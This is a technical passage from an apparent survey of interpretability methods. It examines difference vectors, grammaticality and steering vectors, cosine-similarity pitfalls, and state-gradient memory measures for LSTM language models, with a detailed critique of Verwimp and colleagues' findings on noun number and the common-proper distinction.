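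Some of the remaining variation is related to the noun's meaning. Shafaei-Bajestan and colleagues found 11,749 of the singulars in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and labelled each with one of 26 broad categories. In a two-dimensional map, the offsets for people and the offsets for animals formed separate clusters. A linear classifier assigned 58 per cent of the offsets to the right category. With 411 narrower categories, such as relatives and scientists, it was right 61 per cent of the time.

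Both percentages come from the nouns the classifier was trained on, so they probably overstate how well it would do on new ones. When the researchers predicted the 411 categories from the singular nouns' own vectors, the classifier's F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 61 per cent on training nouns to 32 per cent on held-out nouns.

They suggest that the clusters reflect how groups of things appear in the world. Groups of cars are found in traffic jams and parking lots, while groups of oranges are found in boxes and on plates, so the surrounding words change differently from *car* to *cars* than from *orange* to *oranges*.

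Their method for predicting plurals, CosClassAvg, makes use of this. It adds to each singular the average offset of that noun's semantic category:

*bananas* ≈ *banana* + average offset for fruit

*cars* ≈ *car* + average offset for vehicles

They compared it with adding one overall average (3CosAvg) and with adding nothing. For each prediction, they ranked 30,497 word forms by cosine similarity and recorded how often the right plural was near the top.

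| Method | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular alone | 61% | 74% | 88% | 92% |
| Plus overall average (3CosAvg) | 70% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Plus category average (CosClassAvg) | 79% | 86% | 93% | 95% |

The second column is the most informative because the singular nearly always ranks first. It ranked first for every noun with the overall average, and the correct plural ranked first for only 42 nouns with category averages. If the singular is excluded, CosClassAvg is right 79 per cent of the time.

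The overall average helps predict plurals, and category averages improve the predictions by about as much again. Part of that second gain may be artificial, because the category averages include the nouns whose plurals they predict, and some categories have only five members. Category averages are also longer, with a mean length of 1.2, nearly twice that of the overall average, but part of the difference may be due to chance, because averages of fewer vectors tend to be longer. If the offsets in a category of 29 nouns shared nothing beyond the overall average, their average would still have a length of about 0.83.

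The averages still seem to capture something common to plurals. Of the words closest to the mean vector of all plurals, 79 per cent were themselves plural nouns, with widely varying meanings. But the shared part is small compared with what changes from one noun to the next.

If the same state gradient applies to many individual offsets, an LSTM state's response to their average equals the average of its responses to each one. Large responses can cancel in that average, so a network might retain much of the difference between *car* and *cars*, and between *banana* and *bananas*, but respond only weakly to the overall difference vector. It is uncertain how far this applies to the Leuven networks, since their embeddings have 64 dimensions and most of them come from next-word prediction on a small corpus.

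### Agreement among individual differences

The consequences of such variation are clearer for steering vectors, which are mean differences added to a language model's internal vectors. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the individual differences agreed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, expands on that work. For each behaviour, Braun took the differences from 250 pairs of inputs and measured agreement as their average cosine similarity to the steering vector computed from them.

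The differences mostly pointed in similar directions for the six behaviours that responded best to steering, but they were scattered for the six that responded worst, and some of those were perpendicular to the steering vector.

Braun's comparison of seven ways to construct the inputs suggests that high agreement can also come from something other than the behaviour. In some versions, an instruction before the question encouraged the behaviour in one input and discouraged it in the other. When these instructions replaced contrasting answers, the mean vector from 10 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the one from 500 pairs for most behaviours. Yet these vectors steered the model no more reliably than the others.

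A likely reason is that the same two instructions appeared in every pair and so added the same component to every difference. Steering vectors for the same behaviour, taken from different kinds of input, had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Low agreement suggests that the mean describes few individual cases, but high agreement may only show that every case shares the same confound.

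### Controls for a grammaticality vector

*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) illustrates how much work it takes to rule out such confounds. Li and Kim studied 25 transformer language models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean internal vector of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones, usually taking the vectors at the final punctuation mark. They classified new sentences by the sign of the dot product between each sentence's vector and this difference vector. They normally computed each difference vector from 1,600 sentences and repeated each test 100 times with different samples.

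Before computing any difference, they grouped the internal vectors by the token (word or punctuation mark) at which each was recorded, and subtracted each group's mean from its vectors. Otherwise, a vector that seemed to detect agreement errors might only distinguish *like* from *likes*. This step would not work on the embedding table of an LSTM, where every occurrence of a word has the same embedding, so subtracting the word's mean would leave zero. The closest equivalent is to subtract the mean of common nouns from common nouns and the mean of proper nouns from proper nouns.

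To see what accuracy arises by chance, they also shuffled the grammaticality labels and computed difference vectors from the shuffled data. A vector counted as successful on a set of sentences only if its accuracy was higher than with shuffled labels, both significantly and by at least 5 percentage points. As a further check, they tested vectors from the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical and found no signal beyond noise. Shuffling controls for the fact that any two sets of sentences have a difference vector, but it cannot detect a confound, because shuffling the labels removes the confound along with the property of interest. The singular-plural vector in the worked example would pass such a test easily, despite its component of properness.

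Li and Kim's transfer tests address that problem more directly. They computed difference vectors from a mixed collection of examples from linguistics papers and a textbook, then applied them to 67 sets of sentence pairs, each testing one point of English grammar. The vectors succeeded on 13 per cent of the sets in the smallest model and 94 per cent in the best one.

In another experiment, researchers computed a vector from each of 40 sets of examples and tested it on all 40. Excluding tests on the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate at the end of the sentence by only about 2 percentage points on average. But accuracy was about 7 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, so part of each vector was specific to the examples used to compute it. Sentence length and shared vocabulary explained some of the variation in accuracy, but accuracy remained well above the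 shuffled baseline without their contribution.

The closest counterpart to a frequency control controlled for the probability that each model assigned to a whole sentence. Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable, so Li and Kim reversed the relationship by computing vectors from grammatical sentences among the least probable 20 per cent and ungrammatical ones among the most probable 20 per cent. A vector that tracked probability should then have failed on ordinary sentences, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

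The grammaticality vectors did contain a little information about other correlated properties. Li and Kim applied them to 26 sets of sentences that differed in plausibility, truth, vividness or similar qualities instead of grammar. The vectors succeeded in 11 per cent of these tests, compared with 56 per cent of the tests across grammatical sets. Vectors for the other qualities had about the same low success rate on grammar.

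To find out whether this shared component explained the main result, they removed it by projection. If θ is the grammaticality vector and φ is the vector for another property, the corrected vector is

θ′ = θ − (θ · φ / |φ|²) φ

Performance hardly changed. By contrast, removing the average of vectors from other grammatical tests stopped the corrected vectors from separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. This shows that the projection can remove a signal when φ contains it.

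Projection works less well if φ is itself confounded. In the noun example, the common-minus-proper vector also contains some grammatical number, so projecting it out of singular minus plural leaves a vector proportional to (1, −0.283). The properness component, which should be zero, changes from +0.365 to −0.283. Projecting out the balanced vector (0, −1) instead leaves exactly (1, 0).

Together, these controls are strong evidence that the models, especially the larger ones, represent grammaticality along a direction that is not specific to one construction. The direction is still a weak classifier. Even in the five models with the strongest signal, successful vectors averaged only 67 per cent accuracy on English sentences, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

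A comparable transfer test for nouns would be to compute the singular-minus-plural vector from common nouns alone and check whether it also separates singular from plural names. The test would have limited precision because plural names account for only 244 of the nearly 29,000 noun occurrences in the NLTK sample.

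## Cosine tests of whether the state keeps a property

A difference vector computed from embeddings describes only the embedding table, even if it is free of confounds. Testing whether an LSTM still encodes a noun's number several words later requires examining its state, and cosine similarity can be used for this in two ways. The direct way is to compute the difference vector from states and measure its angle with each later state. Verwimp and colleagues instead kept the difference vector in embedding space and compared it with the directions in that space that most affect the later state.

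### Comparing states with states

A direct test would subtract the network's mean state just after plural nouns from its mean state just after singular nouns. The difference vector has as many components as a state, so its cosine similarity with any later state is easy to compute. If the network stores number along one fixed direction, the cosine should stay positive while the network retains a singular noun and negative while it retains a plural one.

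The cosine test works only after centring, which means subtracting the average state from every state. Suppose that states have two components and share a part, (8, 6). A singular noun adds (0, 1) and a plural noun adds (0, −1), so the two states are (8, 7) and (8, 5). The difference vector, singular minus plural, is (0, 2). Its cosine similarity is 0.66 with the singular state and 0.53 with the plural one, so both nouns look singular. This happens because the shared part cancels in the difference vector but remains in the states, where it adds 12 to both dot products. Subtracting the average state, (8, 6), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosines with the difference vector are 1 and −1.

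Real networks have such shared components. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in ELMo, a language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers, and in the transformers BERT and GPT-2. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In ELMo, this was the case only in the input layer, where a word's vector does not yet depend on its context. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the random-word average from each similarity score.

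Centring the vectors removes the component they share. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that centring lowered the average cosine similarity from 0.362 to 0.002 for cluster centres computed from the internal vectors of Pythia-160m, a small transformer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also centres its vectors before computing any similarity score.

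Averaging makes the problem worse. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models each state as a shared vector μ plus independent noise. An average of many states contains all of μ but much less of the noise. The cosine similarity between an average of m states and an average of n states is therefore roughly

1 / √((1 + c/m)(1 + c/n))

where c is the mean squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of μ. If c is 1, two single states have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and two averages of 100 states each have one of about 0.99. The mean states after singular and plural nouns can thus look almost identical although the network distinguishes them reliably.

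Centring fixes some cosines in advance. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K vectors have equal lengths after centring, their average pairwise cosine similarity is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever their original positions. For two class means this value is −1, so finding that the centred mean states for singular and plural point in opposite directions is not evidence about the network. The cosines of individual states are informative, and it is better to take those states from sentences that were not used to compute the means.

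The choice of centre also matters when one class is larger. In the example above, suppose 78 per cent of the nouns are singular, roughly the share in the Penn Treebank. The average state is (8, 6.56), and centring leaves a number component of 0.44 in singular states and −1.56 in plural ones. If each state also contains unrelated content of length 1, perpendicular to number, the cosine similarities are 0.40 and −0.84. The network would seem to keep number much better for plurals than for singulars. Subtracting the midpoint of the two class means, (8, 6), avoids this imbalance.

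Two difficulties remain even with the right centre. The network might store number in one direction just after the noun and in another a few words later, so the cosine with the original direction would fall even if the network still stored number. Later words can also supply the number again. After "the cats were", the state may indicate a plural because of *were*, whether or not it has kept anything from *cats*.

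### Mapping states back to embeddings

The cosine similarity between a difference vector made from embeddings and the main Leuven network's cell state is undefined, because the cell state has four times as many components. Even if the sizes matched, the cosine would mean little, because nothing makes the third component of an embedding correspond to the third component of a state.

One remedy is to learn a map from states to embeddings. Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019), in *Putting words in context*, did this for an LSTM language model with three layers, which predicts each word from the words on both sides of it. They wanted to know how much of a word's embedding survives in the hidden states. For each layer they trained a map of the form

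r = tanh(W h + b)

where h is the hidden state at a word and r has the size of an embedding. Training adjusted W and b to raise the cosine similarity between r and the word's own embedding and to lower it for five other words of similar frequency. They had about 4,700 training examples and tested the maps on 1,300 others.

| State supplied to the map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
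| After reading the word | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Before reading the word | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The numbers are average cosine similarities between the map's output and the current word's embedding. As a baseline, the average embedding of the ten surrounding words had a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the current word's embedding. The states thus retain much of that embedding, and the layers closer to the input retain more. States from just before the word, which can only contain information that helps predict it, scored below the baseline.

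Aina and colleagues did not test whether this information persists over later words. Their results also do not cover grammatical number, because they used only dictionary forms to exclude the effects of inflection. The same method could be applied to number by training a separate map for each delay, but a high overall cosine would not show that the state keeps number. If number accounts for 5 per cent of an embedding's squared length, a map that loses number completely but recovers everything else would still reach a cosine similarity of √0.95, or about 0.97. A better test would compare the map's outputs for singular and plural nouns along the difference vector.

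A trained map can also score well partly because of what it learns in training, rather than because of what the state keeps. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe with a hidden layer identified parts of speech from ELMo's first LSTM layer with 97.3 per cent accuracy, but could also learn random labels for the same words with 92.8 per cent accuracy. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and only 71.2 per cent on the random labels. Aina and colleagues' map is close to linear, which limits this risk.

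The risk is greater with a more powerful decoder. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to rebuild whole passages from the state of Mamba, a newer recurrent language model. For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the overlap between original and rebuilt text was 98.6 out of 100 for passages of 4 tokens and 66.6 for passages of 256. In news text, the decoder left out 50.8 per cent of the numerals when it worked from this model's state, and 22.7 per cent when it worked from the state of a model about ten times larger. But the decoder started as a copy of the language model, so it could fill gaps using patterns of English it had already learned. It might restore the plural in *flights* from a later *were* even if the state had kept nothing about the noun's number.

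Hossain and colleagues also found that Mamba tends to lose tokens that were rare in its training data, whereas in the Leuven LSTMs, rare words affect the state more than common words do. Both results could hold for a single network, because a word can change the state a lot without leaving enough information to identify it.

### The state gradient

The state gradient requires no trained map, because it uses the network's own response to a change in its input. Take "the cat lies on the mat" again, with the network at *mat*. Changing one component of the embedding of *cat* very slightly, and leaving every other word alone, changes each component of the current state very slightly. The ratio of the two changes is a derivative. With 64 embedding components and 256 state components there are 16,384 derivatives, which form the matrix

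Gₜ,τ = ∂sₜ / ∂eₜ₋τ

Here sₜ is the state at position t and τ is the delay, which is 4 for *cat*. The matrix has one row for each state component and one column for each embedding component. Multiplying it by a small change Δe in the embedding of *cat* gives approximately the resulting change Δs in the state. Backpropagation computes these derivatives as it does in training, but starting from the state instead of the loss.

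In a recurrent network that updates its state linearly, the state gradient has a simple form. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) writes the update as hₜ = Φₜ hₜ₋₁ + Γₜ xₜ, where x is the input and the matrices Φ and Γ can differ between positions. For an input at position j, the derivative is then

∂hₜ / ∂xⱼ = Φₜ Φₜ₋₁ … Φⱼ₊₁ Γⱼ

Each later word contributes one more factor, and the factors must shrink the state for the computation to remain stable. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured influence by a closely related derivative, that of the output instead of the state. They proved that for Mamba and several similar designs, this derivative decays at least exponentially with distance, at a rate that depends on the largest entry of the update matrices. After 20 words, at most about 36 per cent of the influence through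 the state remains if that entry is 0.95, and at most about 12 per cent if it is 0.9.

An LSTM has no such simple formula because an earlier word also has an indirect effect through the hidden state and the later gates, so the result depends on the sentence.

Verwimp and colleagues therefore computed the matrix at every position in the validation text of about 70,000 words and averaged the matrices for each delay. To study one class of words, they averaged only over positions where the earlier word belonged to that class. Positive and negative derivatives can cancel, so the average matrix Ḡ captures only influence that is consistent across contexts.

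### From the averaged matrix to the best-kept directions

Singular value decomposition breaks the averaged matrix into simple parts:

Ḡ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in embedding space, and the vectors uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in state space. A step of length 1 along vᵢ moves the state by σᵢ in the direction uᵢ. The singular values σᵢ are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. No step of length 1 moves the state farther than a step along v₁, so v₁ is the best-kept direction for that delay.

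The decomposition finds these directions without any grammatical labels. To interpret them, Verwimp and colleagues compared them with a difference vector d of length 1. Their first measure is the cosine similarity between d and the subspace spanned by the n best-kept directions. If Vₙ is the matrix whose columns are v₁ to vₙ, the projection of d onto this subspace is VₙVₙᵀd, and the cosine similarity is

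cos(d, Hₙ) = |Vₙᵀ d|

where Hₙ is the subspace. The second measure, relative memory, compares the effect of d with the largest effect that any direction of the same length could have:

m = |Ḡ d| / σ₁

Writing both measures in terms of the directions vᵢ shows how they are related:

- cos² = (v₁ · d)² + … + (vₙ · d)²
- m² = (v₁ · d)² + (σ₂/σ₁)² (v₂ · d)² + (σ₃/σ₁)² (v₃ · d)² + …

The cosine counts the first n directions fully and ignores the rest, however strong or weak they are. Relative memory includes every direction and weights it by its strength. The two measures coincide if the first n singular values are equal and all the others are zero. Verwimp and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the cosine takes the strength of the directions into account, but in 2020 they corrected this to say that it does not.

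### A two-dimensional example

In the toy embeddings from the first section, the plural-minus-singular vector, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8), and the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) distinguishes *cat* from *dog*. Suppose that at some delay the averaged state gradient has the rows (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0.5). A step (x, y) in the embedding then moves the state by (0.3x, 0.4x + 0.5y).

The best-kept direction is v₁ = (0.71, 0.71), which is (1, 1) scaled to length 1. A step along it moves the state by (0.21, 0.64), whose length is σ₁ = 0.67. A step along the other direction, v₂ = (0.71, −0.71), moves the state by (0.21, −0.07), whose length is σ₂ = 0.22.

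| Direction in embedding space | Change in state | Length of change | Relative memory | Cosine with v₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number (0.6, 0.8) | (0.18, 0.64) | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Animal (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.24, −0.02) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The state keeps grammatical number almost as well as it could keep anything. It keeps much less of the difference between the animals, though the cosine with v₁ understates how much, because v₂ also has some effect. With n = 2, the subspace is the whole plane, so the cosine is 1 for both directions and no longer distinguishes them.

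Neither measure depends on the overall strength of the memory. If every number in the matrix were a hundred times smaller, the state would hardly respond to the earlier word, but the two right-hand columns of the table would stay the same. A relative memory of 0.5 at a delay of 30 means the property has half the effect of the best-kept direction, but the effect of that direction might be negligible. Interpreting m over time therefore requires σ₁ as well.

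### Equal variance in every direction

A derivative measures the effect of one unit of change, and the units of an embedding space are arbitrary. A network could store a property at ten times the scale and divide the weights applied to it by ten. Its predictions would not change, but the derivative for that property would be ten times smaller.

Suppose the words' embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. Suppose a unit step along the first axis moves the state by 0.2, and a unit step along the second moves it by 1, in a perpendicular direction. A step of one standard deviation along the first axis then moves the state by 0.2, while one along the second moves it by only 0.1. The uncorrected gradient makes the second axis look five times as important as the first because it doesn't account for how much less words differ along the second.

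Verwimp and colleagues corrected for this in 2020 by transforming the embedding space so that the vocabulary has the same variance in every direction. They first subtracted the mean embedding and computed the covariance matrix C over all the words in the vocabulary. They then used Cholesky decomposition, which finds a triangular matrix D such that

C = D Dᵀ

Multiplying each embedding by the inverse of D gives a transformed embedding, g = D⁻¹e. The covariance matrix of the transformed embeddings is D⁻¹ C (D⁻¹)ᵀ, which is the identity matrix, so each component has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Since e = Dg, the chain rule gives the state gradient in the new space as

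∂s/∂g = G D

The difference vector becomes D⁻¹d. Since (GD)(D⁻¹d) = Gd, the correction doesn't change the predicted effect of the actual difference between the class means. It changes only the scale for judging that effect, which is set by the length of the difference vector and the largest singular value. Any other matrix D with D Dᵀ = C would give the same singular values and angles as the Cholesky factor, because it differs from that factor only by a rotation or reflection of the new space.

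Before the correction, the largest singular value at a delay of 0 was 2.66 for the main network and 0.55 for the one with pretrained embeddings, which suggested that the main network responded far more strongly to its input. After the correction, the network with pretrained embeddings had the larger value. The 2018 comparisons between networks used the uncorrected gradient, so they partly reflect the scales of the two embedding tables.

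The corrected measure depends on the weight given to each word. The covariance matrix weights every vocabulary entry equally, so a name that appears five times in the training text influences the scale as much as a common word like *market* does.

As printed, the definition by Verwimp and colleagues also divides the difference of the class means by its length before multiplying by D⁻¹, which generally changes the length again. Their formula for the cosine assumes that the final vector has length 1. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, take d = (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by D⁻¹ gives (0.6, 8), which has length 8.02. The best-kept direction in the transformed space is the first axis, so the printed formulas give a cosine of 0.6 and a relative memory of 4.0, which is above the maximum of 1. Scaling to length 1 after the transformation gives 0.07 and 0.50.

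The values they report lie between 0 and 1, as they should, so their code may well have scaled the vector at the right point. If it did not, the values for each property are off by a constant factor, because the length of D⁻¹d does not depend on the delay. Each curve would still have the right shape over time, but comparisons between properties might be wrong, because the factor can vary considerably between directions. In the Leuven networks, the most that D⁻¹ stretches a vector was up to 43 times the least.

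### What an unrelated direction would score

A cosine similarity of 0.3 with the best-kept directions is evidence of memory only if a direction unrelated to the network's memory would score lower.

Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, use the fact that a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, projected onto a k-dimensional subspace, has an expected squared length of k/d. The reason is symmetry. The squared components of the vector add up to 1, no component is special, and so each averages 1/d. In a 64-dimensional embedding space, the root-mean-square cosine between a random direction and the n best-kept directions is therefore

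√(n/64)

This gives 0.125 for n = 1, the value already mentioned for two random directions, and 0.28 for n = 5. About one in twenty random directions has a cosine above 0.24 with a single direction or above 0.41 with a set of five. A cosine of 0.3 with five directions is therefore about what chance would produce.

The chance level does not depend on the singular values. Five directions out of 64 span only 8 per cent of the dimensions, however much of the memory they carry, so a random vector is no closer to them at a delay of 40 than at a delay of 0. Verwimp and colleagues advised caution about long delays because the five largest singular values then made up more than 90 per cent of the total, which they wrongly took to mean that they were comparing d with over 90 per cent of the embedding space.

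For relative memory, the singular values do matter. Each term (vᵢ · d)² in the formula for m² averages 1/64, so the root-mean-square value for a random direction is

√((σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₆₄²) / (64σ₁²))

If all 64 singular values are equal, every direction has a relative memory of 1. As one direction comes to dominate, the chance level falls towards √(1/64) = 0.125. The table gives cases in between, along with the ratio of σ₁ to the sum of the singular values, which Verwimp and colleagues use to measure how selective the memory is.

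| Pattern of singular values | σ₁ as share of sum | Chance level of m |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 2% | 1.00 |
| Each 0.95 times the one before | 5% | 0.40 |
| Each 0.8 times the one before | 20% | 0.21 |
| Each half the one before | 50% | 0.14 |
| Only one above zero | 100% | 0.125 |

This makes relative memory harder to compare over time, because the memory of the Leuven networks becomes more selective as the delay grows. If the singular values change from the second pattern in the table to the third while a property's relative memory falls from 0.40 to 0.21, the property has stayed at chance level, though it might appear to fade faster than the rest of the memory. Likewise, a property whose relative memory stays constant may be standing out more and more.

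The published shares of σ₁ put limits on the chance level. At a delay of 29 in the 2018 experiments, σ₁ made up 16 per cent of the sum of the singular values in the network that learned its own embeddings and 50 per cent in the one with pretrained embeddings. With 64 singular values, the chance level must lie between 0.15 and 0.31 for the first network and between 0.13 and 0.18 for the second. A relative memory of 0.25 could be no higher than the average for a random direction in the first network, but would be well above that average in the second.

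### Random splits as a baseline

These formulas assume that an unrelated difference vector is equally likely to point in any direction. If embeddings vary most in the directions the state responds to most strongly, even a meaningless split of the words would score above the theoretical level.

A better baseline would divide the words at random into two classes of the same sizes as the real ones, compute the difference vector, and measure it in the same way at every delay. Repeating this many times would show the range of scores that arise without any grammatical property. Because the state gradient stays the same throughout, the baseline for relative memory would fall as the memory becomes more selective.

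After the variance correction, the whole vocabulary varies equally in every direction, so random splits of it should give scores close to the theoretical ones. Nouns alone may still vary more in some directions than in others, so the splits for singular and plural nouns should use only nouns, preferably assigning them to the two classes within bands of similar frequency.

Verwimp and colleagues did not report such a baseline, but related work contains similar ones, including Hewitt and Liang's control task. Fournier and colleagues compared offsets between related words with offsets between randomly chosen words. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) applies the idea to a cosine between two directions, each of which represents an emotional dimension of word meaning in one language. The procedure shuffles the labels of the words, fits both directions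 again and recomputes the cosine. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a cosine at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

When none of 999 shuffles reaches the observed cosine, p is 0.001. The same formula would work for comparing a difference vector with the best-kept directions.

### A check on synthetic data

To see whether singular values track what a network needs to remember, Verwimp and colleagues trained an LSTM on the artificial language from the first section, which has ten symbols. The fifteen predictable symbols in each cycle repeat the random symbol that opened the previous cycle:

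A, then B fifteen times; C, then A fifteen times; D, then C fifteen times; and so on.

The network has to store *A* while reading the fifteen *B*s because it needs *A* just after *C* to predict the first of the fifteen repetitions. After that, it can copy the symbol it has just read, as long as it also counts the repetitions. Once *D* appears, 32 steps after the first *A*, the network no longer needs *A*.

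The LSTM had 50 units and learned from 16 million symbols. It made only 15 mistakes in 161,345 predictions, not counting the random symbols, which no model can predict. All 15 came at the first repetition after a new symbol.

Verwimp and colleagues then trained a linear discriminant classifier on the cell state. It recovered the current symbol with 93 per cent accuracy and the position in the cycle with 87 per cent. Five dimensions of the cell state held most of the information about position. The classifier recovered the position in 86 per cent of cases from those five alone, but the symbol in only 11 per cent. It recovered the symbol in 93 per cent of cases from the other 45, and the position in 17 per cent. The network therefore stored the symbol and the position in separate parts of its state.

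They averaged the state gradient over the positions where a new symbol appeared and summed its singular values at each delay. The new symbol's influence dropped at delays that were multiples of 16. Within the first 16 steps, it declined and then rose again as the time to predict the symbol approached. After 32 steps, only a slight influence remained. Consistent with this, the classifier recovered the earlier symbol accurately until the end of its repetitions and only slightly better than chance after that. When the average covered all positions, the influence declined without the drops at multiples of 16.

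This is good evidence that the size of the averaged gradient can track what a network needs to retain, including when it no longer needs it, but it does not test the measures for difference vectors. The network received each symbol as a one-hot vector, without an embedding layer, so there were no learned directions to compare. One-hot vectors also vary equally in every direction that distinguishes the symbols, so there was no unequal variance to correct.

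This language also could not provide such a test without changes, because the task depends equally on all ten symbols and so gives training no basis for preserving one difference between them better than another. A suitable language would give each symbol two properties, such as a colour and a shape, and make only the colour matter later. With learned embeddings, relative memory for colour should stay high until the network has used it, while relative memory for shape should fall to the level of random splits.

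## How long LSTM language models keep number and the common-proper distinction

In 2018, Verwimp and colleagues measured how strongly an LSTM's state responds to two noun properties, number and the common-proper distinction. They repeated the measurement in 2020 with a corrected method and a retrained network. Both times, the common-proper distinction had more influence than number after the network had read a few more words. At a delay of 0, when the network has just read the noun, number had slightly more influence than the common-proper distinction in 2018 but less in 2020.

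### The 2018 experiment

Both 2018 networks were trained on the Penn Treebank in sequences of 50 words. One learned its own embeddings, and the other used fixed embeddings from the *Wall Street Journal* corpus. Verwimp and colleagues examined the cell state at delays of up to about 30 words.

In the network that learned its own embeddings, common-proper scored higher than singular-plural on both relative memory and the cosine with the five best-kept directions at every delay except 0, where singular-plural was slightly ahead. Relative memory fell sharply at a delay of 2. The cosine dipped between delays 1 and 9 for singular-plural, and between 2 and 8 for common-proper, and then recovered. The cosine depends only on which directions the state keeps best, so it can rise because other information about the word has faded faster, without the state regaining anything about the noun.

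The network with pretrained embeddings showed a similar pattern, with a smaller gap between the two properties. Beyond a delay of 10, relative memory was only about 0.2 and the cosine was about 0.4.

The paper's conclusion mentions only that the network remembers the singular-plural distinction slightly better than the common-proper one. Its curves support this at a delay of 0 but contradict it at all longer delays. Verwimp and colleagues reported the results for both zero and longer delays in a short workshop version from the same year.

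### The 2020 experiment

For the second experiment, Verwimp and colleagues trained on 200-word sequences to measure delays of up to 50 words. Their software could not compute gradients across sequence boundaries, and 50-word sequences would have left very few positions for the longest delays. They also removed the duplicate end-of-sentence symbol, rescaled the embedding space to equal variance, and averaged the state gradient over nouns only.

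The third noun property tested was the difference between genitives such as *Japan's* and plain forms such as *Japan*. It had the highest relative memory at a delay of 0, almost 0.8. Its relative memory rose slightly at a delay of 1, declined over the middle delays and rose again at long ones. Common-proper was second at a delay of 0 and highest at medium delays. Singular-plural was the lowest of the three and declined gradually. Ranking the properties by cosine gave largely the same order.

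Verb properties scored lower than noun properties. To compare the two groups directly, Verwimp and colleagues also used a gradient averaged over all words. With this gradient, the average relative memory at a delay of 0 was 0.72 for the noun properties and 0.47 for the verb properties. Adjectives scored lower still, with 0.27 for base form versus comparative and 0.28 for base form versus superlative.

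### Why the order changed

The table compares the two experiments. Its last two rows show that results other than those for number and common-proper also changed places.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead at delay 0 | Singular-plural, slightly | Common-proper |
| Ahead at later delays | Common-proper | Common-proper |
| Gradient averaged over | All words | Nouns |
| Embedding space | Original | Equal variance |
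| Training sequences | 50 words | 200 words |
| End-of-sentence symbols | Two | One |
| Words with most effect at delay 0 | Pronouns | Nouns and verbs |
| Network with the more selective memory | Pretrained embeddings | Own embeddings |

The variance correction may explain the difference between the two properties. Let d be a difference vector of length 1, Ḡ the averaged state gradient, and D the matrix that describes how the vocabulary varies. The effect of the property on the state is |Ḡd| without the correction. With the correction, it is |Ḡd| / |D⁻¹d|, provided that the difference vector has length 1 in the transformed space. Relative memory divides this effect by the largest singular value, which is the same for both properties. The correction therefore lowers the relative memory of number compared with that of common-proper if |D⁻¹d| is larger for number, which roughly means that the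 vocabulary varies less in the number direction.

Suppose the uncorrected values were 0.62 for number and 0.60 for common-proper, and |D⁻¹d| was 3 for number and 2 for common-proper. After the correction, the relative memory of number would be only 69 per cent of that of common-proper. Differences of this size are quite possible, given how unevenly D⁻¹ stretched the Leuven embedding spaces.

But the printed formula scales d to length 1 before the transformation instead of after it. If the code did the same, the calculation leaves out the factor |D⁻¹d|, and the correction divides both properties' effects by the same number. The correction then cannot change which property has the higher relative memory, although it could still change the cosines.

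Another possible cause is the switch to averaging over nouns instead of all words. Most words in a text are not nouns, so the 2018 average largely describes what would happen if words like *of* or *said* moved slightly in the singular-plural direction, while the 2020 average covers only words that have the property. Verwimp and colleagues confirmed that noun properties beat verb properties under both kinds of average, but they did not report the same check for number and the common-proper distinction.

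The networks also differed. With the duplicate symbol removed, test perplexity was 95.9 after training on sequences of 50 words and 103.8 after training on sequences of 200. Verwimp and colleagues trained the 2020 network from three random starting points and found similar average memory each time, but they measured the noun properties in only one of the three. Another training run might have reversed the slight lead found in 2018, particularly as the two difference vectors overlapped heavily, with a cosine similarity of −0.59.

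The pronoun results help narrow down the cause. In the 2018 paper, the largest singular value at a delay of 0 was 1.95 for pronouns, 1.66 for nouns and 1.65 for verbs. In the 2020 paper, pronouns fell behind nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Both papers averaged the gradient separately for each word class, so the switch to nouns cannot explain this change. The correction and the retraining were evidently enough to change the ranking. Finding out which change reversed the result for the noun properties would require applying both versions of the method to the same trained network, changing one step at a time.

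### The curves against chance

Verwimp and colleagues took the cosines of about 0.4 in the network with pretrained embeddings as a sign of poor long-term memory. They expected higher cosines because they again mistook a share of the remaining influence for a share of the embedding space. The five directions that the network retains best account for 60 to 80 per cent of that influence.

A cosine of 0.4 is slightly above the chance level of 0.28. Relative memory at a delay of 29 is also above chance, at about 0.2 compared with 0.13 to 0.18. These results are weak evidence that the state keeps some information about both properties, and the unequal variance of the 2018 embeddings may weaken that evidence further.

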